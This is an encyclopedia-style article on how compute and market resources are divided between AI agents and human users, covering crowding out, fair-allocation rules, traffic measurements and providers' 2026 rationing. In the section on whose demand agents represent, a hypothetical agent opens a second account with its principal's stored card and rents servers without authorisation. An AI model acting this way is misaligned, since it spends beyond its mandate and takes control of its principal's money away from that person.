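# Resource allocation between AI agents and humans in shared compute and markets

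## What agents and people compete for, and what crowding out means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as running code, bidding or buying, with little human input at each step. Agents now run on the same computers that answer people's questions, and they buy, sell and set prices in the markets where people shop. Resource allocation between AI agents and humans is the study of who gets how much in these shared settings and of the rules that decide this, such as quotas, queues, prices, auctions and spending limits for agents. Most of the theory predates AI agents and comes from computer science, where engineers had to divide large machines among many users, and from the economics of markets and competition.

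### Two neighbours, one set of servers

One evening, a woman asks a chatbot for help with a letter to her landlord while a programmer leaves six coding agents to work through a list of software bugs overnight. Both pay the same company a monthly fee, and their requests go to the same servers. They share compute, the processing capacity that runs AI models and other software. Engineers measure compute in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or in tokens, the small units of text that providers use to measure and bill a language model's input and output.

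Coding agents use far more shared compute than people chatting with a model. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models as coding agents on 500 real software problems, four times each, and found that an average task consumed about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. An agent works in rounds, and its input grows because each round feeds the whole history back into the model, including the files it has opened and the results of its commands. If a programmer runs six agents overnight and each finishes one average task, together they use about as many tokens as 7,200 such chats. The difference in server load is smaller, because providers can store repeated input and process it with less computation. Token use is also hard to predict. Runs on the same problem differed by up to a factor of thirty, and the models' own advance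 estimates were too low.

A similar case occurred in July 2025, when Anthropic, the company behind the model Claude, told subscribers that some of them were running it around the clock in the background and that this affected "system capacity for all", as VentureBeat reported. Anthropic announced weekly limits, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. In the announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), it mentioned one user on a $200 plan who had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model usage. This is Anthropic's own account, and the figure measures the cost to Anthropic, not how long other subscribers had to wait.

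GitHub (2026), a platform where programmers keep and share code, described the same imbalance in its coding assistant Copilot, where a quick question and an agent session of several hours could cost the user the same amount. That spring, during a wider shortage of compute, GitHub tightened usage limits and paused new sign-ups for most of its individual plans, which shut out some people who had no account yet. It warned that service would otherwise get worse for everyone.

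### Whose demand it is

The programmer is the agents' principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The woman with the letter is a direct user, who uses the service without an agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, call the demand for agents a "derived demand" because people run agents for the results. The programmer's agents, for example, use tokens because the programmer wants working software. The programmer and the woman are therefore two subscribers competing for the same servers, one with six agents and one with none. A rule that shut agents out would also shut out whoever they act for, which might include a blind shopper who finds most websites unusable.

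Delegating to agents can increase demand. A person negotiating over a flat gives up when they run out of time or patience. An agent is limited instead by compute, as Shahidi and colleagues point out, so it can start negotiating months early, hold many negotiations at once and keep them going. Errands that nobody would have bothered with also become worth delegating. One principal with a modest subscription can place more requests in a night than many direct users combined.

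An agent's demand is usually some person's demand, except when the agent exceeds its mandate, which is what its principal has authorised it to do, spend, acquire and hold. Suppose that one of the six agents, short of capacity at three in the morning, opens a second account with the programmer's stored card and rents more servers without authorisation. The programmer now loses out too, and the ordinary remedy of charging principals until they cut back works badly on someone who is asleep and never made the choice. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agents that operate independently of individual humans to outnumber personal assistants. Many of those will still have a principal, since an agent that serves no individual may well serve a company. The hard cases are purchases that no person or organisation would accept as theirs.

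### Five routes of crowding out

Crowding out occurs when agents' demand, speed or market power reduces what people obtain. Measuring it requires a comparison with what the same people would have obtained without the agents, which nobody observes directly. The comparison has to be made separately for each person, because a programmer may gain more from an agent's overnight work than a neighbor loses, and the neighbor has still lost something.

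Using up one's own allowance does not count as crowding out. In December 2026 OpenAI merged the usage allowances for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex but left quick "Instant" chat out of the total, as *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) had explained in advance. One subscriber in TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes. This is annoying and leaves less for the subscriber's other work, but no other person's agent used that allowance.

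Agents can crowd people out by five routes:

- Higher prices: firms that run agents bid up the hourly rent of a chip until a student who could afford it in spring no longer can.
- Longer queues: applicants' agents send an employer thousands of tailored applications, and the one that somebody wrote by hand waits for weeks.
- Faster purchase: an agent buys the last twenty concert tickets while a fan is still typing in a card number.
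- Better bargaining: a landlord's agent negotiates with forty prospective tenants at once, and the tenant who haggles alone ends up paying more.
- Coordinated pricing: the pricing agents of two petrol stations each learn that the other matches any cut at once, so both keep prices high and every driver pays.

These problems call for different remedies. Enough new chips can lower prices and shorten queues, so that the student and the programmer both get what they want. More supply does little about bargaining, and it may do nothing about coordinated pricing, which can happen even without a shortage. Giving everyone an agent would not fully solve the problem either. Tomašev and colleagues cite early experiments in which the more capable of two AI assistants negotiated the better deal for its user, so the gap between people with and without agents may be replaced by one between people with good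 and poor agents. As an example of unequal speed, they cite share trading, where algorithms already respond to the market in fractions of a second and people cannot.

An economist could fairly object to the first item on the list. When a price rises because other buyers value the resource more, the market is working as it should, and the higher price funds more capacity. Whether the student has a valid complaint depends on what the student was owed.

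### What a person may be owed

A human claim is the access, or the share of value, that a person is owed under a stated rule, whether that person uses it directly or through an agent. Some people who call for such claims want guaranteed access, meaning that a certain amount of service is available when a person needs it. Others want an equal share that its owner may sell. Still others want protection from unfair prices, which are usually judged against the competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round of competition.

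A provider with 100 units of capacity an hour and ten subscribers could set aside 20 units as a reserved floor, which is capacity for direct users that agents' demand cannot take. The woman can then get her letter written at any hour, provided the direct users together need no more than 20 units. The floor secures access, but it doesn't make shares equal or limit prices. The programmer may still take 70 of the other 80 units, and the provider may charge whatever it likes for them.

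Now suppose that each subscriber owns 10 units and may sell them. The woman sells hers in the morning at the market price and has none left when she wants to write a letter that evening. She has received her full share, but as money. Defenders of tradable shares will say that she chose this, and critics will answer that people short of cash tend to sell first. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar scheme, in which everyone's agents start with equal budgets, and concede that people without agents would need some further provision.

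Price protection can fail her too. Even if no seller overcharges, demand from other programmers may push the competitive price above what she can pay, or agents may have bought the hour's capacity before she sits down. OpenAI's exemption for Instant chat comes closest to guaranteed access, because it stops a subscriber's coding from using up the right to chat. But the servers may still be full when the subscriber wants to chat.

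### Tests for judging a rule

Once someone has decided what people are owed, a few tests from economics and computer science can help judge a rule for dividing resources. An example in lecture slides from Princeton has 10 units of capacity and three users, here called Ana, Ben and Carla, who want 8, 6 and 2 units.

Max-min fairness makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the next smallest, and gives nobody more than they ask for. Equal thirds would give each person 3⅓ units, but Carla needs only 2, so Ana and Ben split the remaining 8 and get 4 each. This division is also envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's allocation to their own. Carla has all she can use, and Ana and Ben have the same amount.

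The sharing incentive requires that nobody does worse than with their own separate share. With three separate machines of 3⅓ units, Ana and Ben would each get less than the 4 they get from pooling, and part of Carla's machine would sit idle, so pooling passes. The test takes each person's share as given, however. *No justified complaints* (2011) defines the requirement relative to each user's entitlement, and entitlements need not be equal; a subscriber who pays ten times as much may have a larger one. Whoever sets the entitlements therefore determines a good part of the outcome.

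A rule is strategyproof if nobody gains by misreporting what they need or value. If Ben asks for 10 units instead of 6, he still gets 4. If Carla asks for 8, she gets 3⅓ but can use only 2, so she gains nothing unless she can sell the surplus. A market with equal budgets is not always strategyproof either. In an example from UC Berkeley slides, one of two users doubles her stated need for memory, and her share of the processors rises from 55% to 60%.

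Honesty about needs also doesn't settle who counts as a claimant. Suppose Ana poses as three users, each asking for a third of her 8 units. There are now five claimants, and the rule gives each of them 2 units, so Ana collects 6 while Ben drops from 4 to 2. This is identity splitting, in which one principal poses as many claimants to collect many shares. The Princeton slides show the same split of 6, 2 and 2 when the first user is openly given a weight of three, as a provider might do for a premium customer, whereas Ana gave herself that weight. A rule that treats each of the programmer's six agents as a separate claimant gives the programmer six shares even if nobody lies.

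Efficiency has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, which economists call Pareto efficiency, a division is efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The division 4, 4, 2 meets this test, but so does 8, 2, 0, which leaves Carla with nothing. In the strong sense, efficiency is measured by the total benefit to everyone, and it can conflict with fairness, most visibly when users need several resources at once. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extended max-min fairness to that case by equalising each user's share of whichever resource that user needs most heavily.

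*The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026) applies the method to three users. Two mainly need one resource, say processors, and the other mainly needs a different one, say memory. Each gets 5/11, about 45%, of the resource that matters most to them, well above the third that a separate share would provide. Another division, of 33%, 51% and 76%, also passes the sharing and envy tests and yields 18% more in total. But it would cut one user's share from 45% to 33%, and that user may not care about the higher total.

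How far a fair rule must fall short of the best fair total depends on the number of resources. For two resources, Lou and Luo construct a rule that is strategyproof, envy-free and efficient in the weak sense, and that satisfies the sharing incentive. Its shortfall shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows. They prove that this is impossible with three or more resources. In the worst case, any rule that is strategyproof, satisfies the sharing incentive and doesn't use randomness can deliver as little as a third of the best fair total with three resources, and a quarter with four.

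## Measuring whether agents are displacing people from compute

To judge a quota or a reserved floor, an assessor needs to know what people get with it and what they would get without it. For compute, useful measures are how long a request waits, how often the provider refuses it, what a unit of service costs, and how good the answering model is. The assessor needs separate figures for direct users and agents, because agents can send so much of the traffic that a combined average mostly describes the service agents get.

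### What to record

Waiting time has two parts, the delay before the first word of an answer and the speed at which the rest arrives. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an estimate of the world's capacity to run models by the research group Epoch AI, uses 35 tokens a second as the rough minimum speed that feels acceptable. Comparisons should use requests of similar length, since an agent's request with 100,000 tokens of input takes longer even on an idle server. Slow cases also matter more than the average, because quick service at dawn doesn't help someone who waits two minutes every evening.

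A count of refused requests should include cases where a service tells a user to wait until their allowance resets. It will still miss people who have stopped trying and people who could not open an account, as happened when GitHub paused new sign-ups.

A fall in the average price of a token doesn't show that compute is less scarce, because the average also depends on which tokens people buy. *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the average price of a paid token on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, fell by 83% between early January and mid-November 2026, while paid use rose 44-fold. But developers were moving their easier tasks to cheaper open models, as Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* describes, and a growing part of the traffic was repeated input, for which providers charge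 little. The average could have fallen a long way without any single product getting cheaper. An assessor should track the price of the same task, done equally well, from month to month.

Quality is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a provider that is short of compute can use a weaker model to answer every request promptly and at the same price. Lennart Heim, who formerly led research on compute at the think tank RAND, described this method in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. ChatGPT has an automatic mode that chooses which model answers, and Anthropic started to offer its smaller Sonnet model by default. Much of this is sensible, since a question about the weather doesn't need the best model. But a decline in quality will look like normal service unless someone records which model answered and how much thinking the provider allowed it.

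Service for direct users could decline for reasons other than agents, such as a popular new feature, a broken data centre, or a firm's decision to spend more compute on research. A provider could determine whether agents are the cause by holding back their background work during randomly chosen evening hours. Suppose direct users wait 3 seconds in those hours and 5 seconds in other evening hours, and the provider refuses 1% of their requests instead of 4%. Agents' background work would then be adding 2 seconds to the wait and causing the provider to refuse three more requests in every hundred. Outsiders can't run this experiment, so they have to rely on weaker evidence, such as traffic counts.

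### Agents' share of the traffic

Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reported that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic and humans for 1.4 trillion. The article appeared on 3 October, but the numbers probably describe a single day in August. The venture capital firm a16z published a ratio of nearly five to one on 21 August, according to PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops*. The two figures also total 8.7 trillion, close to the daily average implied by Sacra's estimate of 250 trillion tokens a month at about that time. By October, OpenRouter was handling roughly three times as much.

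The primary data are newer and show a larger imbalance between agents and people. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that agents first used more tokens than people on 6 February, and used about seven times as many in the last week of September. Each month OpenRouter labels every API key, the code that identifies a customer's software, as agentic, human or mixed. It bases the labels on behaviour, such as how often the key calls tools and how quickly one request follows another, rather than asking customers. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that agentic keys accounted for 76% of 790 trillion tokens in October, up from 8% a year earlier.

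People's use of OpenRouter grew over much of the period in which agents' share rose from 8% to 76%, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that agents displaced people. October's total was nearly 25 times January's, which puts January at about 32 trillion tokens. If late September's seven-to-one ratio of agent to human use still held in October, human keys used about 86 trillion tokens that month, more than two and a half times January's entire traffic, including agents'.

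Growth in people's use of compute doesn't rule out displacement either, because they might have used still more without the agents. Suppose agents take 80% of the compute delivered by each of two providers. The first delivers 150 units, and its direct users get the 30 they want. The second can deliver only 100 units, so its direct users get 20, although they also want 30. The agents' share is the same at both providers, but only the second provider's direct users have lost anything. The time of day also matters, because an agent working at three in the morning may be using chips that would otherwise be idle.

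Token counts also overstate how much compute agents use, because much of their input is cached, meaning it is repeated text that providers have stored. OpenRouter found that cached input made up just under 90% of agents' tokens in September, and output only about 1%. People in a chat window mostly send new text, and about 12% of their tokens are output, the most expensive kind.

These differences make agents' lead much smaller in cost than in tokens. At the prices of Claude Sonnet 5, which OpenRouter uses as its example, a million agent tokens cost about $0.51, while a million human tokens would cost $2.30 to $3.00, depending on how much of the input is new. If both groups use the same model, agents' sevenfold lead in tokens becomes a lead of 1.2 to 1.6 times in cost. Cost is only a rough guide to server load, though, because cached input takes little calculation but occupies scarce memory.

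OpenRouter is a small and unusual sample. It handles roughly 1% of the world's model use, according to its chief operating officer in SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*. Requests from people using ChatGPT in a browser do not go through OpenRouter, so the agents' share elsewhere may be much lower.

### Whether supply keeps up with demand

If capacity grew faster than demand, agents could multiply without anyone having to wait. Epoch AI tested this in May 2026 by estimating how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce. The estimate assumed that every GB200 and GB300 chip Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 was running Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on Epoch's index. These 3.4 million chips provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

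A model first reads its input and then writes its answer one token at a time. Reading is limited mainly by how fast the chips calculate. Writing is limited by how fast they can fetch data from memory, because each new token requires the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the stored record of the text so far. Serving many users at once helps, since one fetch of the weights then serves all of them. For a rack of 72 GB200 chips, with requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, Epoch AI calculated that a group of *B* users needs about 1.5*B* milliseconds of calculation and 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds of fetching. The two can overlap, so the slower one sets the pace:

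time per round ≈ max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*) milliseconds

The two sides are equal at about 870 users. Each additional user raises the rack's total output up to that point, after which the total stays flat and everyone's answers slow down in proportion. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, which are typical of coding agents, the turning point comes at 130 users. This is the physical reason an agent's long requests can slow another user's short one.

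Epoch AI then accounted for a common shortcut, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. After comparing its predictions with 111 real test runs, it cut its estimate for one rack from 640,000 output tokens a second to 400,000. Across all racks, the estimate ranges from 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests to 500 million for the longest. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow by a factor of about 3.4 each year.

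Demand is less certain. Google's token counts and estimates for all providers combined have both been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimated that demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta and Apple do. The table shows how long demand would take to catch up with supply if both kept growing at their current rates.

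| Input per request | Capacity, output tokens a second | Catch-up time at low demand | Catch-up time at high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 months | already exceeded |

Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was probably near, above all for agents' long requests. The range in the table is too wide to support much more than the direction of that conclusion. Epoch AI stresses that nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind today's demand are, and that price changes and more efficient models affect the growth figures. The demand range covers only programmers. The capacity figure assumes that every chip serves customers, but Heim mentions reports that about 60% of compute went to research and development.

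Caching complicates the comparison of supply and demand. Epoch AI modeled each request as a single exchange, with the chips processing the whole input from scratch. Agents rarely need that now, which suggests that the capacity for long requests is larger than the table shows. The tenfold growth in demand probably counts cached tokens in full. On OpenRouter, the cached share of agents' tokens rose from about 60% in January to nearly 90% in September. With a shift of that size, a tenfold rise in agents' tokens would mean only about a threefold rise in the new text and output that require most of the computation, and supply could roughly match that.

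A later finding also suggests more capacity. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power was therefore doing nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. The 4.6 figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 3.4, which described one fixed model at fixed request lengths. Even so, using it in the same calculation lengthens the longest catch-up time from 4.3 years to nearly six years, and the one in the middle row from five months to a little over six months. Demand would still overtake capacity if it really grew tenfold.

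### How Anthropic and OpenAI rationed compute in 2026

Global estimates can miss a shortage at one company. Anthropic ran short of compute in the spring of 2026 and reduced both the quality and the quantity of what its users got. Boris Cherny, who leads its coding agent Claude Code, acknowledged that the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. Some weeks later, in late March, Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up their allowance faster during peak hours. According to Scientific American, some of the heaviest users posted screenshots showing that they had reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes.

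On 4 April Anthropic stopped covering outside agent tools under its flat monthly fee, beginning with OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents around the clock. Subscribers could still use such tools but had to pay for the usage separately. Anthropic wrote in an email to customers, which firloop posted on the forum Hacker News in *Tell HN*, that "these tools put an outsized strain on our systems" and that it had to put customers of its core products first. It offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, and a refund to anyone who preferred to leave.

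Commenters on the forum disagreed about the reason. One argued that every plan already had a hard limit, so it made no difference which program used the tokens, and that Anthropic wanted to keep people on its own tools, which can also run tasks on a schedule. Another replied that subscriptions cover their costs only because most people leave much of their allowance unused, and guessed that an OpenClaw user consumes six to eight times as much as a person. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* noted that the change also gave Anthropic more control over its prices and margins, and that OpenAI had hired OpenClaw's creator.

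Anthropic's actions after buying more compute fit the capacity explanation better. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company announced that it would take all the capacity of a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. On the same day, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on its paid plans and dropped the peak-hour reduction for individual subscribers. But it did not bring outside tools back under the flat fee, so the commercial motive may also have played a part.

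Heim thinks OpenAI had more compute to begin with, but the company was also choosing how to use it. It began closing Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using Codex rose to four million a week. It then introduced the merged allowance for ChatGPT and Codex in December.

Heim expects compute to stay scarce and companies to raise prices eventually, but he says that for now they prefer limits "so everybody gets the experience". These episodes show that compute was scarce and whose use the companies cut first, but not how much direct users had lost. Anthropic could find out from its own records, because a large block of agent traffic should have shrunk overnight on 4 April. If direct users' waiting times and refusals fell over the following days, comparing the same hours and similar requests, the outside tools had been crowding them out. If neither changed, the tools had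 mainly been costing Anthropic money.

### Cloud processors and public websites

Agents also need ordinary processors, the kind that run websites and office software, to run the programs they start or test. 董's *Agentic AI新趋势* summarises an August 2026 report by The Information on a shortage of these processors at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In May, AWS executives told engineers to save computing capacity wherever they could so that enough would remain for customers. One engineer said servers that used to take hours to get now took days. AWS replied that it could still meet the needs of the vast majority of internal and external customers.

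A consultant who helps companies use AWS had seen no shortage of the capacity that customers had reserved by contract. However, spot capacity, which is spare capacity that AWS sells at a steep discount and can take back at two minutes' notice, had become hard to get in bulk. The shortage therefore fell on AWS's own engineers and on spot buyers, who had the weakest claims to capacity. An assessor who surveyed only contract customers would have found no displacement. It is uncertain how much of the displacement agents caused, because memory chips and data centre space were also scarce.

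Public websites have a similar problem but are less able to charge for use. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted 57.5% of web-page requests as automated in June 2026, according to advertising industry guidance cited by PPC Land. That was the first year in which automated requests outnumbered human ones. The automated category covers far more than agents, including search engines' crawlers and programs that copy whole sites, and the count doesn't measure whether human visitors had to wait for a page.

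Attempts to separate agents from people can also harm people. Akamai's *Identifying agentic automation behavioral telemetry part 2* found that the human visitors its detection model mistook for agents tended to open a page, click one link and leave. A site that blocked everything its detector flagged would turn some of these visitors away and log them as agents. A count of people refused access would then miss them unless the site checked its refusals against a sample of visitors known to be human.

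### Whether everyday users lose much

Epoch AI argues that even if the shortage pushes up the price of the best models, everyday users need not lose much, because smaller and cheaper models soon match today's best. The most expensive models would be used for work such as coding, where they earn back their price, and everyone else would use slightly older models.

The evidence so far supports this. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. People who run a model at home don't compete with agents for a provider's servers, and last year's best model is probably good enough for the woman writing to her landlord.

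In a negotiation, or a contest for a job or a flat, the advantage a person gets from a model depends on how it compares with the other side's. A tenant whose model is several months behind the landlord's can lose money even while both models improve. Small models also run on much the same chips as large ones. Epoch AI itself notes that efficiency creates new demand as more uses become worth paying for, so agents may take up the cheap capacity too. Running a model at home only partly avoids this competition, because AI data centres are buying up memory chips, which Heim expects to make phones more expensive.

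An assessor could measure much of this by running a fixed set of everyday tasks, some easy and some as hard as checking a long contract, every month from ordinary free and $20 accounts, at busy and quiet hours. For each run, the assessor would record the wait, any refusal, which model answered and a grade for the answer. The assessor would also run the same tasks on the best model available at any price. The lag for ordinary accounts is the number of months since the best model first reached the grade they get today.

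If Epoch AI is right, grades on the ordinary accounts will keep rising and the lag will stay at a year or less, however much agents' traffic grows. Evidence against its view would include a growing lag, or grades or waiting times that worsen at busy hours but not at quiet ones. A letter's grade doesn't predict the rent that will be agreed, so to measure bargaining the assessor would have to make the ordinary account's model negotiate against the best one and record the price each side gets.

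## Sharing compute by quotas, queues and priority

A provider whose direct users wait too long can add capacity or raise prices. It can also change whom it serves first and how much each customer may use, as Anthropic did with its peak-hour limits. Engineers developed most of these priority and quota rules for older shared machines.

Suppose a provider can supply 100 units of compute an hour. Eighty direct users request 1 unit each. Four owners each run 50 agents, and every agent also requests 1 unit. Total demand is 280 units, nearly three times capacity.

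### First come, first served

The simplest rule serves requests in the order they arrive. *Justitia* (2025) explains that widely used programs for running language models do this because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. If the 280 requests arrive in random order, direct users can expect 28.6 of the 80 units they want. If the owners have set their agents to start on the hour, direct users get nothing, because the agents' 200 requests reach the queue before anyone has finished typing. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Fernandez, 2026) shows that software can judge each request correctly and still let the first agent to arrive use up everything.

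The order in which a cluster runs jobs matters only when there is a shortage of compute. In *FAIR-Compute*, a study of British research computing, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) simulated a crowded cluster with jobs modelled on those of an American cluster. Jobs waited 113 minutes on average under first come, first served, and 81 minutes under a rule that ranked them by size. When the researchers replayed the American cluster's real and much lighter traffic, the average wait was under six minutes with every rule they tried.

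An operator can recognise the failure by a jump in waiting times whenever scheduled agents start. Short requests also take many times longer than they would on an idle server, even though the servers' total output looks normal.

### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how fast one account can send requests. The usual method is the token bucket, whose tokens are permits and have nothing to do with tokens of text. With a bucket of 20 permits and a refill of 5 a minute, it works like this:

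1. The account starts with a full bucket of 20 permits.
2. Five permits arrive every minute, and any that don't fit are lost.
3. When a request comes in, the software checks whether the bucket holds enough permits to pay for it. A short question might cost 1 and a long document 10.
4. If there are enough, the software deducts them and passes the request on. Otherwise it refuses the request or holds it until the bucket has refilled.

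Over *t* minutes, the account can use at most 20 + 5*t* permits. A person who asks three short questions never notices the limit. An agent that sends 30 at once gets 20 answers, and after that only five a minute.

A fixed limit does not change with how much others are using. To guarantee that usage never exceeded 100 units, the provider in the example would have to limit each of its 84 principals to 1.19 units an hour. Each direct user would still get 1 unit, but each owner would get only 1.19, and about 15 units would go unused. With a limit of 10 units, demand could reach 120, and the order of arrival would again determine who gets served.

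Refusals can also create more traffic. Agents that share a machine usually don't know about one another. An agent that can't see why its command failed may keep retrying and make the shortage worse, according to *ToolSched* (2026). In a test in *HiveMind* (2026), eleven agents shared one Anthropic account key. Three crashed, wasting about 135,000 tokens of work, and the other eight survived because their requests happened to be spread out. One remedy in *HiveMind* is to cut an agent's sending rate sharply after a refusal and raise it again slowly. Warning signs of a badly set limit are refusals while servers are idle and bursts of identical requests each time the buckets refill.

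### Max-min fairness and who counts as a claimant

Max-min fairness avoids the idle capacity by giving whatever one claimant doesn't need to the others. The provider can calculate the shares by raising all allocations at the same rate. Claimants drop out when they have enough, and the others continue until nothing is left. If every principal counts as one claimant, all 84 reach 1 unit, which uses 84 units. The direct users then drop out, and the remaining 16 units give each owner 4 more, for a total of 5. If every agent counts as a claimant, the 280 allocations reach only 0.357 units each before capacity runs out.

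| Rule | Each direct user | All 80 direct users | Each owner | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, agents arrive first | 0 | 0 | 25 on average | 0 |
| Fixed quota per principal | 1 | 80 | 1.19 | 15.2 |
| Max-min, each agent a claimant | 0.357 | 28.6 | 17.9 | 0 |
| Max-min, each principal a claimant | 1 | 80 | 5 | 0 |
| The same, but one owner poses as 50 | 0.75 | 60.2 | 37.6 for that owner, 0.75 for the others | 0 |

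Under max-min fairness, direct users get 28.6 units or 80 depending only on who counts as one claimant.

Counting principals isn't always right, though. Suppose each owner is a clinic whose 50 agents book appointments for 50 different patients. All 280 requests are then made for people, but the clinics' patients get a tenth of a unit each while people who log in themselves get a whole unit. Equal shares of 0.357 units would treat them alike. The provider could instead give each clinic a weight of 50, but it would need evidence that the patients exist and are not also logging in themselves.

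Identity splitting is the main attack on these rules because the count decides the outcome. *A Review of Techniques to Mitigate Sybil Attacks* (2012) describes it by its computer security name, the Sybil attack. If one owner in the example opens 17 accounts, they get 17 of the 20 units left for owners, and the other three drop from 5 units each to 1. Direct users have lost nothing at this point, so their complaints won't reveal the attack. They start to lose units when the owner opens an eighteenth account, and at 50 accounts they are down to 60 units.

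Fernandez proves that no rule can stop owners from gaining capacity by running more agents if it ignores who controls each agent, because an owner's share then equals their fraction of all agents. In a simulation with three owners, one ran eight of the twelve agents and got two-thirds of the capacity. A quota per owner held that owner to one-third. *Computable Fairness* (Park and Kim, 2026) proposes a cap on any single agent's share, but an owner can get around it by running more agents. Fernandez's proof takes the list of who controls which agent as given, and compiling that list is the hard part. A provider can link accounts that share a payment card, but proving that an account belongs to a distinct person is a separate problem. Signs that an owner is splitting agents across accounts include the number of accounts growing faster than the number of payment cards, and groups of accounts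 that start and stop together.

Equal sharing also slows some agents down. Two agents that each need a whole machine for ten minutes both finish after twenty if they share it equally. If they take turns, one finishes after ten minutes and the other still finishes after twenty. *Justitia* makes this objection to schedulers that always serve whichever customer has received the least so far.

### When requests need several resources

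A request needs both calculation and memory. Dominant resource fairness hands out tasks one at a time, always to the user whose largest share of any one resource is currently the smallest. For example, a help desk and a programmer might share 100 units of calculation and 100 of memory. Each help-desk chat needs 3 units of calculation and 1 of memory, and each of the programmer's agent sessions needs 1 of calculation and 3 of memory. If they split both resources in half, each can run only 16 tasks. Under dominant resource fairness, each runs 25. The help desk then uses 75% of the calculation and 25% of the memory, the programmer uses the rest, and nothing is idle.

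The method assumes that each task needs resources in fixed proportions, but an agent needs more memory as its history grows. When the assumed proportions are wrong, chips sit idle while requests wait for memory.

Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, measure delay instead, since a shortage of any resource costs time:

slowdown = (running time + waiting time on the shared server) / running time alone

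If a job takes 10 minutes alone and 30 minutes on a shared server, its slowdown is 3. The normalised slowdown is this figure divided by the slowdown the job would have with an equal share of the server. If an equal share is a third of the server's speed, the expected slowdown is also 3, so the normalised slowdown is 1. A higher figure means the job received less than its fair share.

Lee and colleagues used this measure on 100 agents replayed from records of GitHub Copilot. Keeping an agent's cached history in memory while it waits for a command to finish, as servers often do, cut the median normalised slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0 compared with first come, first served. But it raised the 99th percentile from 6.6 to 10.7, because other agents were left waiting for memory.

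Their own scheduler, Duru, serves the agents that are furthest behind first and admits a badly delayed one even when the memory budget is full. It reduced the 99th-percentile figure by 44% on average, and its throughput was between 92% and 127% of that of the systems it was compared with. Duru counts an agent and all its helpers as one job, so starting more helpers doesn't earn a larger share, but an owner who starts 50 separate jobs still gets 50 shares.

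When requests with very long and fairly short inputs ran together, the normalised slowdown of the shorter ones was 19% to 24% higher. The tests involved only agents, but this result suggests that people's requests would also be slowed, because their questions are usually even shorter.

### Priority classes and a reserved floor

Priority classes let some requests go ahead of others. Lee and colleagues list the classes that cloud companies already sell: reserved capacity with guaranteed speed, priority service, standard service, and discounted batch work that finishes when there is room. But the owners of agents can buy priority too, so it protects direct users only if the provider assigns it according to who is making the request.

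If the provider in the example puts direct users first, those users get their 80 units and the agents share the other 20. On an evening with 100 direct users, the agents get nothing, and their oldest jobs may wait for days. The usual remedy is ageing, which raises a request's priority the longer it waits. *Fairness-Aware and Latency-Controllable Scheduling for Chunked-Prefill LLM Serving* (2026) combines waiting time with the amount of input still to be read, so short requests usually go first but long ones eventually get their turn. However, ageing weakens the protection for people, because an agent's job that has waited all day will outrank a question somebody has just typed.

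A reserved floor prevents this because it applies regardless of the priority the agents' jobs have reached. In the example, a floor of 80 units covers the direct users' full demand, even if an owner splits jobs across 50 accounts, provided those accounts can't pass as direct users. However, the floor wastes capacity when few direct users are active. At three in the morning, with ten of them awake, 70 of the 80 units would be idle.

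Agents can use idle capacity for background work if they stop when a person needs it. They should save their progress regularly so that little work is lost. If they save every five minutes and can stop only then, a person may have to wait up to five minutes, so the provider should also keep a few units free for new requests. Agents must release memory as well as processors, because a paused agent whose history stays in memory can still block a person's request.

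FAIR-Compute's simulations suggest that such protection need not slow jobs much. In one simulation, an overloaded cluster could send jobs to a quieter one. Sending each job wherever it would finish soonest cut the average wait from 128 minutes to 4. Moving jobs only when the receiving cluster had spare capacity cut the average wait to 9 minutes. The simulations did not measure how much the receiving cluster's own users suffered without this rule.

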